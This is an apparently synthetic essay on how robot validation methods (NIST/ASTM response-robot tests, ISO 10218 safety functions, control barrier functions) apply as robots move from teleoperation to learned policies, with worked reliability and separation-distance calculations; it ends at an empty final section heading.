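# Validating robots that learn: from teleoperation to self-supervised autonomy

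## Teleoperated, scripted and learned control, and the claim that testing lags

Robot validation means gathering evidence that a robot does what people need, safely enough, in the place where they will use it. Its methods developed around teleoperated and scripted robots. A person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance, seeing through its sensors and commanding its movements. A scripted robot runs a program in which engineers wrote its movements and conditions in advance. The official vocabulary still reflects this history. ISO (2021), the international standards body, lists "a task program" among the parts of an industrial robot system, and a later ISO draft defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy".

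Many newer robots run a policy instead of this kind of task program. A policy is a function that turns sensor readings into actions. It is usually a neural network whose parameters are learned from data. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes down in full what the robot will do.

### One task under different kinds of control

Putting a mug upright on a shelf is a simple enough task to illustrate each kind of control. *kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gave this task to a robot arm at MIT and defined the goal so that a tester can check it by measurement. It marks the centre of the mug's bottom and the centre of its top. The robot must find a movement T that brings the bottom point onto a chosen spot, so that ‖T·p_bottom − p_target‖ = 0. A second term penalises any tilt of the line between the two points away from vertical. This goal is a specification,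 meaning a statement of required or forbidden behaviour against which someone can check a system. It covers where the mug ends up, but not the path of the arm or what else is on the shelf.

Under teleoperation, the robot's behaviour comes from the operator, who watches a camera picture and steers the gripper. A tester can check whether the gripper goes where the operator sends it and how far the picture lags. Whether the mug arrives upright also depends on the operator's skill, so a test of the whole task measures the person and the machine together.

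Under scripted control, the robot follows a program written by engineers, often a finite state machine. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines one by a finite set of states, a set of possible inputs, and rules that give the next state and the output for each pair of state and input. For the mug, the states might be "search", "grasp", "lift" and "place", and one input might be "gripper closed on nothing". A tester can check the pairs one at a time. The textbook gives the example of a parking gate with four states and five inputs, which make twenty pairs, and lists eight representative rules. A tester could see on paper that none of the eight covers a car arriving while the gate is coming down. Checking a system against its specification is called verification, and scripted control suits it well. However, the number of states can grow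 combinatorially with the number of factors in the decision, and the robot has no useful response to a situation for which nobody wrote a rule.

Behaviour cloning replaces the rules with recordings. An operator drives the robot through the mug task many times, often by teleoperation, and each recording pairs what the robot sensed, x, with the action the operator took, u. Training then adjusts the policy π until π(x) is close to u across the recordings. The operator now works during training instead of during use. Boston Dynamics takes this approach with its humanoid Atlas, collecting teleoperation data to train the models behind the robot's manipulation, as Oitzman (2025) reports in *From teleoperation to autonomy*.

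A tester can compare a cloned policy's actions with the recorded ones, but close agreement is weak evidence that a mug will reach the shelf. Gammelli and colleagues explain that each small error takes the robot into a slightly different position from any the operator was in. A gripper that is a centimetre off gets a camera view that no demonstration contains, so the next action is worse and the errors compound. One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, and retrains on the answers. To test the finished policy, the tester mostly relies on rollouts, which are attempts at the task from start to success, failure or timeout, and counts the successes.

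Compounding errors are one case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Making policies larger has not removed the problem. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews the large general-purpose robot policies, cites probing studies that still find a gap between understanding an instruction and carrying it out reliably under such a shift.

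Validation is broader than verification. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses an ISO definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST applies the same wording to AI systems in its risk management framework. The MIT mug trials show how a robot can meet its specification and still fail at its intended use. Manuelli and colleagues wrote the goal by hand but trained a neural network on 21 ordinary mugs to find the two points. They then tried 40 other mugs, in 118 trials by their protocol, and all but two trials ended within 5 cm of the target. In one of the two failures, the robot set a child's mug on the shelf upside down. The mug had been lying with its handle out of view, the network confused top with bottom, and the training data included no mugs of that size.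 The planner met its written constraints using the wrong points, so a check of the plan against the specification would have passed it. Only someone looking at the shelf could see the mistake. Validation for a household with children would need to include small mugs.

### Three meanings of "self-supervised"

*Loss is its own Reward* (2016) distinguishes supervised training, which fits f(x) to a label y that a person supplies for each example, from self-supervised training, which fits f(x) to s(x), a label computed from the data itself. Roboticists use "self-supervised" for three different sources of that label, and each requires different work from a tester.

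**Pretraining on unlabelled images or video.** In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a learned numerical summary of patches hidden from it. They then froze that network and trained a second one, on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, to predict what the camera would show after a given movement. The second network is a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The robot video had no rewards or labels for success or failure, but people had teleoperated the arm to produce it.

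To move a cup, the system receives goal pictures of the cup in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. It samples possible movements, predicts the result of each, carries out the one it predicts will come closest to the picture, and then plans again, taking about 16 seconds per action. Over ten trials in each of two laboratories, it picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time, against 15% for a behaviour-cloned policy. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only twenty trials and one baseline. Unlike cloning, this method lets a tester compare each prediction with the next camera frame. But Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, so the success rate applies to that placement.

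*Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (Nava, Guzzi and colleagues, 2018) treats learning from labels supplied by the robot's own sensors as the meaning of self-supervision specific to robotics. The small wheeled robot in the study had a camera, which sees far but is hard to interpret, and proximity sensors, which detect obstacles clearly but only within about 10 cm. If the robot drove forward and a proximity sensor then fired, that reading became the label for the camera image taken moments earlier. Ninety minutes of unattended driving produced 50,000 training examples. The paper also describes a grasping project by Pinto and Gupta in which a force sensor determined whether each of 50,000 attempts had succeeded. A mug-handling robot could learn in the same way which parts of a mug give a firm hold.

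The tester now has to examine the sensor that produces the labels, because a miscalibrated one will put the same error into thousands of the labels the robot learns from. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Supervised Learning of Spatial Perception Tasks* (2021) notes that earlier work assumed ideal sensor readings and position estimates, and aims to handle noisy ones.

In **self-graded practice**, the robot tries to shelve a mug, checks with its camera whether the mug is standing, and uses the result to change its policy before trying again. Carnegie Mellon University's *Innovative Framework Drives Autonomous Learning and Task Mastery* describes mobile robots that practise with little human help, using rewards that combine human knowledge with the robot's own observations. The grader also needs testing, because one that checks only for an upright mug might well pass a mug wedged against the item next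 to it.

This last kind of practice overlaps with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Training maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Video pretraining and sensor labelling give the network a target for every example, either the hidden patch or the later sensor reading. Reinforcement learning gives only a score for what the robot did, so the robot must try other actions to find out whether they score better. When the robot computes that score itself, the training is both self-supervised and reinforcement learning.

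None of these terms specifies whether the policy keeps changing during testing. If the policy is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed once testing begins, a tester can pool the results of all rollouts because they come from the same policy. If the robot learns between attempts, the hundredth rollout tests a different policy from the first, and a good average may hide a recent decline. Nava and colleagues point out that self-supervised robots can adapt on the spot with fresh data, but in their own evaluation they trained first, then tested without further adaptation in places absent from the training data.

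### Kolhar's five levels

In *We know how to build smarter robots*, published in the trade publication The Robot Report in June 2026, Kolhar (2026) argues that testing has fallen behind advances in robot control. Kolhar is a staff test automation engineer at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, but presents the views as his own. He sorts robots by how the machine produces its behaviour, using a scale from a March 2026 paper. That paper, *Standardizing Robot Control Levels* (2026), faults the familiar driving-automation levels for sorting vehicles mainly by how attentive the human must be.

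| Level | Source of the behaviour | Testing that Kolhar proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Teleoperation | A live operator | Structured test suites; hardware-in-the-loop tests, which run real robot hardware against simulated surroundings |
| 1: Imitation | Behaviour cloning from recorded demonstrations | The same, plus deliberate tests outside the training data |
| 2: Supervised real-time learning | The robot pauses when uncertain, and a person's correction changes its later behaviour | Separate tests of the uncertainty detector and of the policy update; a record of every intervention |
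| 3: Self-supervised learning | Trial and error, with the robot marking its own successes and failures | Mathematically specified and verified limits on the learning; stress tests in simulation before real use |
| 4: Reinforcement learning | Optimisation through continuous interaction with the surroundings | Large-scale randomised simulation, adversarial environments, and rules for what the policy must never do |

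He thinks listing test cases stops working at Level 4 because the range of possible behaviour is too large. He also criticises the common risk-analysis method of multiplying ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. This method gives a catastrophic failure rated 10, 1 and 1 the same score as a minor one rated 1, 1 and 10. For robots that share what they learn across a fleet, he wants the sharing mechanism tested too, since one compromised robot could send a harmful update to the rest.

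Kolhar argues from experience and does not survey how robot makers test, so the article cannot show how wide the gap is. Hsu (2026) similarly argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, a column in the Taiwanese technology paper Digitimes, that existing safety frameworks were built for deterministic systems in controlled environments. Standards bodies are still working on testing methods. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific techniques in an appendix, partly because some of them are not mature.

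The ordering of the levels is harder to accept, because they are defined by different things that vary separately. Level 0 depends on who is in control, Levels 1, 3 and 4 on where the training signal comes from, and Level 2 on whether the robot learns during use. *AutoMate* (2024) describes an assembly policy trained with behaviour cloning, then DAgger, then reinforcement learning. Its training methods place it at Levels 1 and 4, with a step that resembles Level 2. But the researchers evaluated it after training, when it was a finished policy that a tester could measure with repeated trials, and it succeeded in about 80% of attempts across 20 assemblies. A simple obstacle detector that keeps learning from its bumper, by contrast, has no fixed version. The label "self-supervised" can mislead testers in a similar way. The V-JEPA 2 robot's networks stayed fixed during its trials, so a tester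 who applied the Level 3 methods because of the label would be verifying a learning process that was not running.

Scripted robots, for which much of the existing testing was developed, have no level of their own. Kolhar also probably sets the level at which test lists break down too high. He calls testing at Levels 0 and 1 relatively tractable, yet a cloned policy that works from camera images already faces more possible inputs than anyone could list. He partly acknowledges this by calling for tests outside the training data. Formal verification is limited too. In the case of the upside-down mug, a proof about the plan would not have corrected the network's mistake about which end was up. Limits on speed or force are easier to guarantee, because engineers can enforce them outside the learned policy.

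These objections don't refute his best point, which is that when a robot learns in use, someone has to test how it learns as well as the behaviour it has learned so far. Whether that applies to a given robot depends on which of three changes have occurred in it.

One is that no operator is watching the gripper and correcting a bad grasp, so the robot must detect trouble itself or have protection that works even when it doesn't. Scripted arms have worked without an operator for decades, but with a complete program and a fixed version.

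There is also no full specification. A tester can still measure whether the mug stands within 5 cm of its mark, but has no written account of everything the arm may do on the way there. This can be true even when a person supervises every movement.

The last is that a learning robot has no fixed version. A robot that passed a test on Monday may have different parameters by Friday, even if an operator drives it and only its obstacle detector is learning. A test result therefore needs a version attached, and someone has to decide how much further learning the result can cover.

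## The NIST and ASTM tests for remotely operated response robots

The most developed test suite for teleoperated robots comes from emergency work. In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security began sponsoring NIST to find ways to measure robots that inspect suspicious packages, search collapsed buildings or carry sensors into a chemical spill. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes the finished tests through a committee on which robot makers, emergency responders and test administrators are equally represented. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, a web page last updated in October 2024, the suite has more than 50 test methods for ground, aerial and maritime robots, and buyers have used the ground tests to specify over $60 million worth of robots.

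NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* defines a test method as an apparatus, a procedure and a metric. The apparatus is a repeatable physical version of a task, usually cheap enough for any team to build. The procedure is a script for the administrator and the operator, and the metric is the number they record at the end.

During a test, the operator sits out of sight and sound of the apparatus and relies on the robot's cameras and other sensors. The robot's developer chooses this operator, whom NIST calls the "expert", so the score represents roughly the best the robot can do. NIST advises developers not to promise customers better performance. Other operators then compare their results with the expert's. A bomb technician who completes tasks at half the expert's rate scores 50%, which falls in NIST's example "proficient" band of 40 to 79%.

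NIST's *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods* (2022) gives the formula "Mission Success = Robotic System Capabilities + Remote Operator Proficiency". The two don't simply add, since a skilled operator can't make a short arm reach a high shelf. Testing with expert operators keeps the operator's contribution near its maximum, which makes robots easier to compare. But each developer brings a different expert, so the scores still compare combinations of robot and operator.

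Every result belongs to a named configuration of the robot. NIST lists hardware details, such as wheels or tracks, batteries, radios and arms, and a robot with a changed configuration should go through the whole suite again. A maker who returns to show an improvement faces a shorter set of make-up tests, including endurance, radio range and ramps. A tester could treat newly trained parameters as a new configuration in the same way, but choosing the make-up tests would be harder. Engineers can work out that a heavier arm will affect balance and battery life, whereas retraining a policy can change its behaviour on tasks nobody meant to change.

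### Putting a tool into a hole

One of the dexterity tests in NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) requires a robot to insert a tool into five holes, each 8 mm wide, in a 120 cm piece of lumber. The robot must approach three of the holes perpendicularly, at different heights, and the other two at an angle. The tool's shaft is 4 to 5 mm thick, which leaves at most 2 mm of clearance on each side.

The operator drives the robot up to a block with five holes, lines the tool up with a hole and pushes it in. Touching the hole with the tip earns one point, and getting the tool 25 mm deep earns four more, so the five holes are worth 25 points. The robot on NIST's sample form scores 16 points by filling three holes and only touching a fourth. The time limit is typically five or ten minutes. The administrator then moves the block further away in steps of 30 cm, or to another shelf height between the floor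 and 180 cm, and can repeat the trial in the dark. Diagonal rails on the floor tilt the robot, and the operator has to correct for the lean using only the camera picture.

A robot may miss a hole because its arm is too short, the camera view is poor or the operator judges depth badly. To help distinguish these causes, NIST records synchronised video of the robot from at least two angles, of the operator's display and of what the operator is trying to do. With a learned policy, the last view would be empty. An engineer could log the policy's commands, but could not tell from them what the policy had misidentified as the hole.

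### What 80% reliability with 80% confidence means

The trial form for a driving test in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) includes the pass rule for the suite's usual target of 80% reliability with 80% confidence. To pass, a robot needs at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one, or 30 with three. Each repetition is a lap along a 24 m line, which the robot must keep underneath it. Faults include letting the line show at the robot's side, touching the robot, and giving the operator visual or audible help.

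Reliability, R, is the share of repetitions that would succeed in the long run. If each repetition has the same chance of success and doesn't depend on the others, the chance of at most k faults in n repetitions is

P = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · (1 − R)ⁱ · Rⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to place i faults among n repetitions. Setting R = 0.8 gives the chance that a robot right at the target passes. A worse robot has a smaller chance, so the confidence is at least 1 − P. For ten clean repetitions the sum has a single term, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. For twenty with one fault it is 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.069.

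| Repetitions | Faults allowed | Chance that an 80% robot passes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 3 | 12.3% | 87.7% |

All three figures are well above 80%, but they assume that the tester fixed the number of repetitions beforehand. Under NIST's procedure, the tester may stop after ten clean repetitions and otherwise continues to 20 and then 30, which gives the robot three chances to pass. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time passes at ten repetitions in 10.7% of tests, at 20 in a further 2.9%, and at 30 in a further 5.9%. The total is 19.5%, so the whole procedure gives about 80.5% confidence, almost exactly the stated target. An older sample form in NIST's guide is printed with "80% / 85%", which is correct for each row in the table but not for the whole procedure.

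Repeated trials weaken the guarantee, because NIST lets a robot attempt a test as many times as it needs and lets the developer withhold an unsuccessful trial. Any trial after the initial one must run to 30 repetitions, which helps, but a robot that succeeds in 80% of repetitions still has about a 46% chance of passing at least one of four trials. The form records the trial number, so a buyer should check it.

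The target is modest. NIST's guide includes a fictional form for a stair-climbing test in which the robot loses a track, flips over and later drops its camera, but still passes with 27 good repetitions out of 30. If a mission needed five tasks in a row at 80% reliability each, with no retries, it would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An operator can improve on that by noticing a failed attempt and trying again. Sponsors can set a stricter target. To show 95% reliability with 80% confidence, a robot would need 32 repetitions without a fault. Comparing two policies or showing that a harmful fault is rare generally takes many more.

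The formula's assumptions fit people and policies differently. A person may improve or tire over 30 repetitions. A frozen policy won't, but if every repetition starts with the same block, lighting and tool position, ten successes may provide little more evidence than one. In either case, the 80% applies only to this apparatus as the administrator set it up.

### From the apparatus to the field

According to NIST, a robot and its operator will probably fail at the real tasks if they can't complete a representative set of tests. Those that complete the set reliably are much more likely to succeed in a deployment, "even with the increased complexity of unknown environments".

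This inference is reasonable when a person controls the robot. Someone who can guide a tool into a hole in a block by video will recognise the same problem in the lock of a bus door. They can slow down when the picture is confusing, approach the lock from another side, or give up and report back. The 25 points measure how well the operator handles the robot, but not this ability to adapt, which everyone takes for granted.

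One of NIST's practice scenarios depends heavily on human judgment. The operator sends a robot from 150 m away into a commuter bus containing a briefcase, a backpack and a box, which may be under a seat, on a seat or on an overhead shelf. The robot should carry out the heaviest package it can of each type. If a package won't come out, the robot should disrupt it, meaning disable the suspected bomb, where it is. Somebody has to judge when another pull is not worth trying. NIST embeds standard test pieces in scenarios like this one so it can compare scores there with scores in the laboratory. The comparison gives some direct evidence of how well laboratory performance carries over, although NIST acknowledges that such scenarios are less repeatable.

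A learned policy could do well on the block without any of the operator's understanding. NIST wants people to practise, and writes that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody". A bomb technician who practises on the apparatus builds a skill that is useful elsewhere, but a policy that practises on it is training on the test. A developer could build the block from the published dimensions, record a thousand demonstrations on it and train a policy that scores 25 out of 25. That policy might be relying on the colour of the wood, or on the metal insert that NIST recommends for protecting each hole, and neither would be present on the bus.

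Nobody appears to have run that experiment on a NIST block, but experiments with other learned policies suggest the risk is real. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, describes a study by Dasari and colleagues that tested five learning methods in two laboratories, with set-ups as alike as the researchers could make them. The tasks were pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping, and results varied by about 20% between the laboratories. Dasari and colleagues concluded that "absolute performance numbers on a benchmark task are meaningless". Two laboratories are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and NIST's apparatuses are easier to copy than a kitchen task. Still, NIST says buyers can compare results from any participating facility, and that claim needs checking for learned policies. V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to camera position also suggests the risk is real.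 In both cases the task stayed the same and only the set-up changed, which is a much smaller change than going from a block to a bus.

The other half of NIST's inference, that a robot with a low score will do badly in the field, also weakens. A policy that has learned from hundreds of real door locks might fail on the block because it has never seen one, while a human operator would work out what to do in a minute. A low score is still good evidence when the cause is physical, such as an arm that can't reach or a motor too weak for the robot to climb.

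Defenders of the suite can reasonably reply that a performance test needs no knowledge of the controller. Testers record whether the tool goes into the hole, and they trust a human operator's score without knowing how the operator made decisions. That is enough for many purposes. Battery life, radio range and lifting strength depend mostly on the machine. A buyer can check that a delivered robot still performs close to the original result, for which NIST suggests a threshold of 80%. A tester can also compare a frozen policy with a human operator on the same block.

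If the test conditions are a fair sample of the field, a robot's success rate carries over to the field regardless of what controls the robot. NIST's apparatuses aren't a fair sample, because NIST deliberately made many of them abstract so that different facilities could reproduce them. Using a robot's performance on an abstract block to predict how it will handle a bus door therefore requires some knowledge of the person or policy controlling it. Testers have long experience of how human skills transfer, but they know much less about how any particular policy's skills do.

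Some tests in the suite already include elements the operator can't predict. In the inspection tasks, the operator must identify which way the gap in a small ring faces, and the administrator picks the directions at random from eight. A maze search begins from a random starting point. In early results from that test, robots found between 65% and 100% of 20 hidden targets, and their operators identified between 26% and 100% of the ones they found. To test learned policies, testers could also choose the hole positions, materials and lighting on the day, from a range that resembles the intended use. Developers then couldn't rehearse the exact test, and testers still wouldn't need to know how the policy works.

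### Scoring autonomy by the operator's time

NIST has allowed for some autonomy since early on. It encourages features that let a robot right itself after a fall, centre itself between obstacles or drive back into radio range. Administrators score these robots like any others and also record the percentage of time the operator interacts with the system, which NIST calls a rough measure of workload.

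That percentage omits most of what matters once the operator leaves. Suppose two robots each complete 27 of 30 repetitions and each need the operator for 5% of the time. One stops and calls for help whenever it can't confirm its grip. The other never calls, but its operator sees the tool slipping and takes over. They get identical scores because correcting the robot through the controls is a normal part of remote operation, not a fault. Without an operator, the first robot would stop and wait, while the second would carry on with a loose tool. To tell them apart, an administrator would have to record who started each intervention, what the robot had detected by then, and what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. The last requires letting some failures happen, which is easier in tests with harmless objects such as wooden blocks than in work on suspected bombs.

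NIST expected to go further and define levels of autonomy by the complexity of the missions a robot could complete. By 2022 it had prototype courses for autonomous robots. *Ground Tests* (2022), the companion document on manoeuvring and mobility, describes them as stacked wooden pallets with steps, drops to avoid, and doorways set at 120% of the robot's width. NIST calls the pallets "not particularly challenging" for teleoperated robots. The suite's difficulty settings suit a human operator, and a course that is easy for an operator may be hard for a policy.

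### Legged robots and humanoids

The same document lists 39 ground tests, of which 20 were published standards, 11 were in balloting and 8 were prototypes. NIST's main page for the suite, *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, still described its scope as "remotely operated" systems when NIST updated it in August 2024. That description still fits the work of the suite's main sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the department had first responders in El Paso assess a four-legged robot built on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Responders move it remotely into a hazardous area and look around through its cameras.

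For legged robots, NIST has prototype terrains made of plastic crates, on which it has tried Spot. Much of the newer work is happening elsewhere in ASTM International, which has set up a separate subcommittee for legged robots, including humanoids, that run semi-autonomously or fully automatically. In July 2023, ASTM proposed a test of whether a walking robot stays upright when something disturbs it, and the proposal still had a draft number in Norton's slides of October 2025. The test would replace the informal practice of kicking a robot or hitting it with a hockey stick. The black-box argument works well here, since a measured push is the same whether engineers wrote the walking controller or a network learned it.

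Older test procedures don't always work on new types of robot. Norton reports that an ISO procedure for measuring how precisely an industrial arm returns to a position gave consistent results on a conventional arm but not on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a custom controller. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather describes an 18-month study by an IEEE group that called for new tests of stability and falling.

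In April 2026 NIST proposed a benchmark for humanoids, according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026). The *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* is a small set of walking and handling tasks that represent the minimum physical abilities to expect of a humanoid. NIST notes that the last rigorous comparison of humanoids was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research competition for which NIST designed the tests in 2013 and 2014. Most of the new tasks derive from NIST's earlier standard methods and come with well-tried apparatus and metrics. But developers can rehearse them as thoroughly as the earlier tests, so a policy that passes will need separate evidence that it can cope with a building it hasn't seen.

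## Industrial robot safety standards and limits placed outside the learned policy

Factories rely more on evidence about what a robot can't do than on capability tests such as NIST's. Engineers can protect workers from a heavy arm without predicting everything its program might command, as long as separate equipment will slow or stop the arm before it hurts anyone. If that protection works for any program, it might also work for a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

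### How ISO 10218 protects people from a scripted arm

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot's design and manufacture, and Part 2 covers its installation in a working cell with tools, sensors and guards. ISO published a revision in 2025, the first since 2011. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) lists the main changes, including new robot classes with matching test methods, and cybersecurity requirements. The revision also includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and makes explicit the functional safety requirements that the old edition left implicit. Functional safety means that the parts of a control system that protect people must be dependable. For example, a broken wire in an emergency-stop circuit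 should stop the robot, not disable the button.

The process starts from a known application. For example, a company might install an arm that takes mugs off a conveyor and packs them into boxes. The installer lists what people do near the arm, such as clearing a jam or changing a box, and how each activity could injure them, such as by trapping a hand or the arm hitting someone's head. The installer judges how severe and how likely each injury is, then redesigns the cell or adds a guard or safety function.

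A safety function is engineered separately from the robot's task program and reduces risk whatever that program does. A protective stop halts the arm when, for example, someone opens the gate in the fence around it. Speed and separation monitoring slows the arm as a person approaches and stops it before they touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to cause injury.

Scripted control makes the risk assessment easier because the installer knows the tool, the parts and the path, and can watch the program run a full cycle. Once the safety functions are in place, they don't depend on that knowledge.

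### Calculating a separation distance

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual calculation and a realistic set of numbers. A person walks straight towards the arm at v_h = 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at speed v. The system takes T = 0.15 s to react, and then the arm slows at a = 2.5 m/s². At least C = 0.25 m must remain between them when the arm has stopped. The distance at which the arm must start to react is

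S = v_h · (T + v/a) + v · T + v²/(2a) + C

The first term is the distance the person walks before the arm stops. The next two are the distances the arm travels while the system reacts and while it brakes.

| Arm speed | Time to stop | Person walks | Arm travels | Required distance, with 0.25 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.35 s | 0.56 m | 0.13 m | 0.94 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 1.48 m |
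| 2.0 m/s | 0.95 s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 2.87 m |

A controller can also solve the equation for v and use the result as a speed limit. When the person is 1 m away, the arm may approach at no more than 0.56 m/s, and at 0.49 m it must stand still.

The formula includes the braking rate, which depends on the load, but nothing about the task program. If a heavy part cut the braking rate to 1.5 m/s², the distance at 1.0 m/s would grow from 1.48 m to 2.04 m. An installer therefore needs to know the heaviest part the arm will carry and calculates the distance for that part.

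### The case for leaving the policy unvalidated

Applied to a learned policy, the argument has four premises:

1. Every serious injury the robot could cause in this application involves a dangerous value of some physical quantity, such as position, speed, distance or force.
2. The safety function measures those quantities reliably, and engineers know which values are dangerous.
3. Whenever a value approaches its limit, the robot can still reach a safe state in time.
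4. The policy can't switch off or bypass the safety function.

If all four are true, no output of the policy can cause a serious injury, so nobody needs to validate the policy for safety. Someone still needs to test whether it does the job, since an arm inside a fence could drop every mug without seriously injuring anyone.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the policy works. Engineers don't need a written description of the robot's behaviour, and the same safety function protects people from every later version of the policy. An arm could retrain every night without anyone repeating the safety analysis, as long as the arm was still used for the same application.

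*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for air hockey. Its safety layer restricts any general-purpose policy to actions that keep the robot within its constraints. The layer kept a puck-hitting robot from colliding with its surroundings without extra safety training for the policy. Air hockey suits the method because the table has fixed edges and a collision is easy to define.

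### A fenced arm, a knife and a falling humanoid

The argument works well for a fenced arm. The fence keeps people out of reach, opening the gate triggers a protective stop, and the brakes hold the arm in place. Even a thrown part, which is an unlikely hazard, can travel only so far. If a separate limiter keeps the gripper below 2 m/s, a part released horizontally from 1.5 m up lands about 1.1 m away, so the installer can place the fence accordingly. A neural network may throw a part in ways no programmer would, but it can't throw one faster than the gripper moves. The remaining validation mostly concerns broken parts and lost production.

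A robot handing someone a knife with no fence between them could offer the handle or the blade at the same distance, speed and grip force, so the quantities that its safety function measures don't distinguish a safe handover from a dangerous one. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to show what physical safety filters can't infer. A force limit doesn't distinguish them either, because pressure depends on the contact area. A push of 50 N produces a pressure of 0.5 megapascals through a fingertip of 1 cm², but 50 megapascals through a knife tip of 1 mm².

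Under ISO 10218, an installer who knew that a scripted robot would carry a knife would cover the blade or rule out the handover. For a general-purpose robot that takes spoken requests, nobody has assessed this task, because nobody knew that someone would ask for it. The owner could lock the knives away, which would restore the conditions assumed in the risk assessment but make the robot less useful. Or engineers could add a rule that the blade must never point at a person. To enforce it, the robot has to recognise knives, find the blade and locate the person, which probably requires another neural network. Validating that network may be a much smaller job than validating the whole policy, but the safety function would then depend on a learned component.

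Cutting the power to an industrial arm normally applies its brakes, but cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid does not make it safe, because it stays up only while its balance controller is running. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall walks at 1.0 m/s and its makers use the 1.48 m separation distance calculated above. If the safety function cuts its power at that distance from a person, the robot is tall enough that it can fall on them.

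A better response is to step back, crouch or sit down, all of which require balance. If a learned policy does the balancing, the safety function is no longer independent of that policy. Engineers can write a separate crouching controller, but they have to show that it works from any posture the policy might put the robot in, such as halfway up a step with a box in its arms.

Stopping can be dangerous even when the robot doesn't fall. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The faster stop might be the right choice with cold water but the wrong one with boiling water. The gentler stop also needs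 more room, since a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 22 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds.

### Control barrier functions

A plain protective stop waits for a limit and then halts everything. Control barrier functions let a controller make smaller corrections earlier. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state, x, that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. They then allow only commands, u, for which

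dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The nearer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. A robot that begins inside the safe region stays there, because h can shrink towards zero but can't cross it.

For a simple case, let h be the distance to a person standing still, minus 0.25 m, and let γ be 2 per second. At 0.75 m from the person, h is 0.5 and the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. If the policy asks for 0.6 m/s, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it asks for 1.5 m/s, the filter sends 1.0. At 0.35 m the limit has dropped to 0.2 m/s. With several joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second, looking for the permitted command closest to the one requested:

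minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

This simple version ignores braking time. Parma and colleagues include it by basing h on the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person if the arm began an emergency stop now, given the person's current speed and acceleration. They compared their filters with ordinary separation monitoring in 15,000-second simulations of pick-and-place work near a moving person. The ordinary method kept the arm exactly on its path but stopped it so often that it finished only 41 laps. With a barrier-function filter that let it swerve, the arm finished 994 laps, but a swerving arm can hit a nearby machine. A second version of the filter limits how far the arm can stray and lets it slow down along its path, which cut the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

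The comparison used recorded human movements, so the simulated person never reacted to the arm. It also used a planned path rather than a learned policy. If a cloned policy controlled the arm, a swerve forced by the filter could put the arm in positions that no demonstration contains. The filter would still keep the arm away from the person, but the policy might then fail at its task or repeatedly push against the limit.

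The guarantee depends on the sensors, the model of the robot's motion and there being at least one permitted command. When the optimisation has no solution, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as the motors allow, which is sensible for their ceiling-mounted arm but not for a humanoid in mid-stride. They located the person with a camera system that tracks 18 points on the body, backed up by a combined radar and camera sensor. If both missed the person, the filter would work as designed but would not keep the arm at a safe distance from them.

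### What formal verification can prove about a policy

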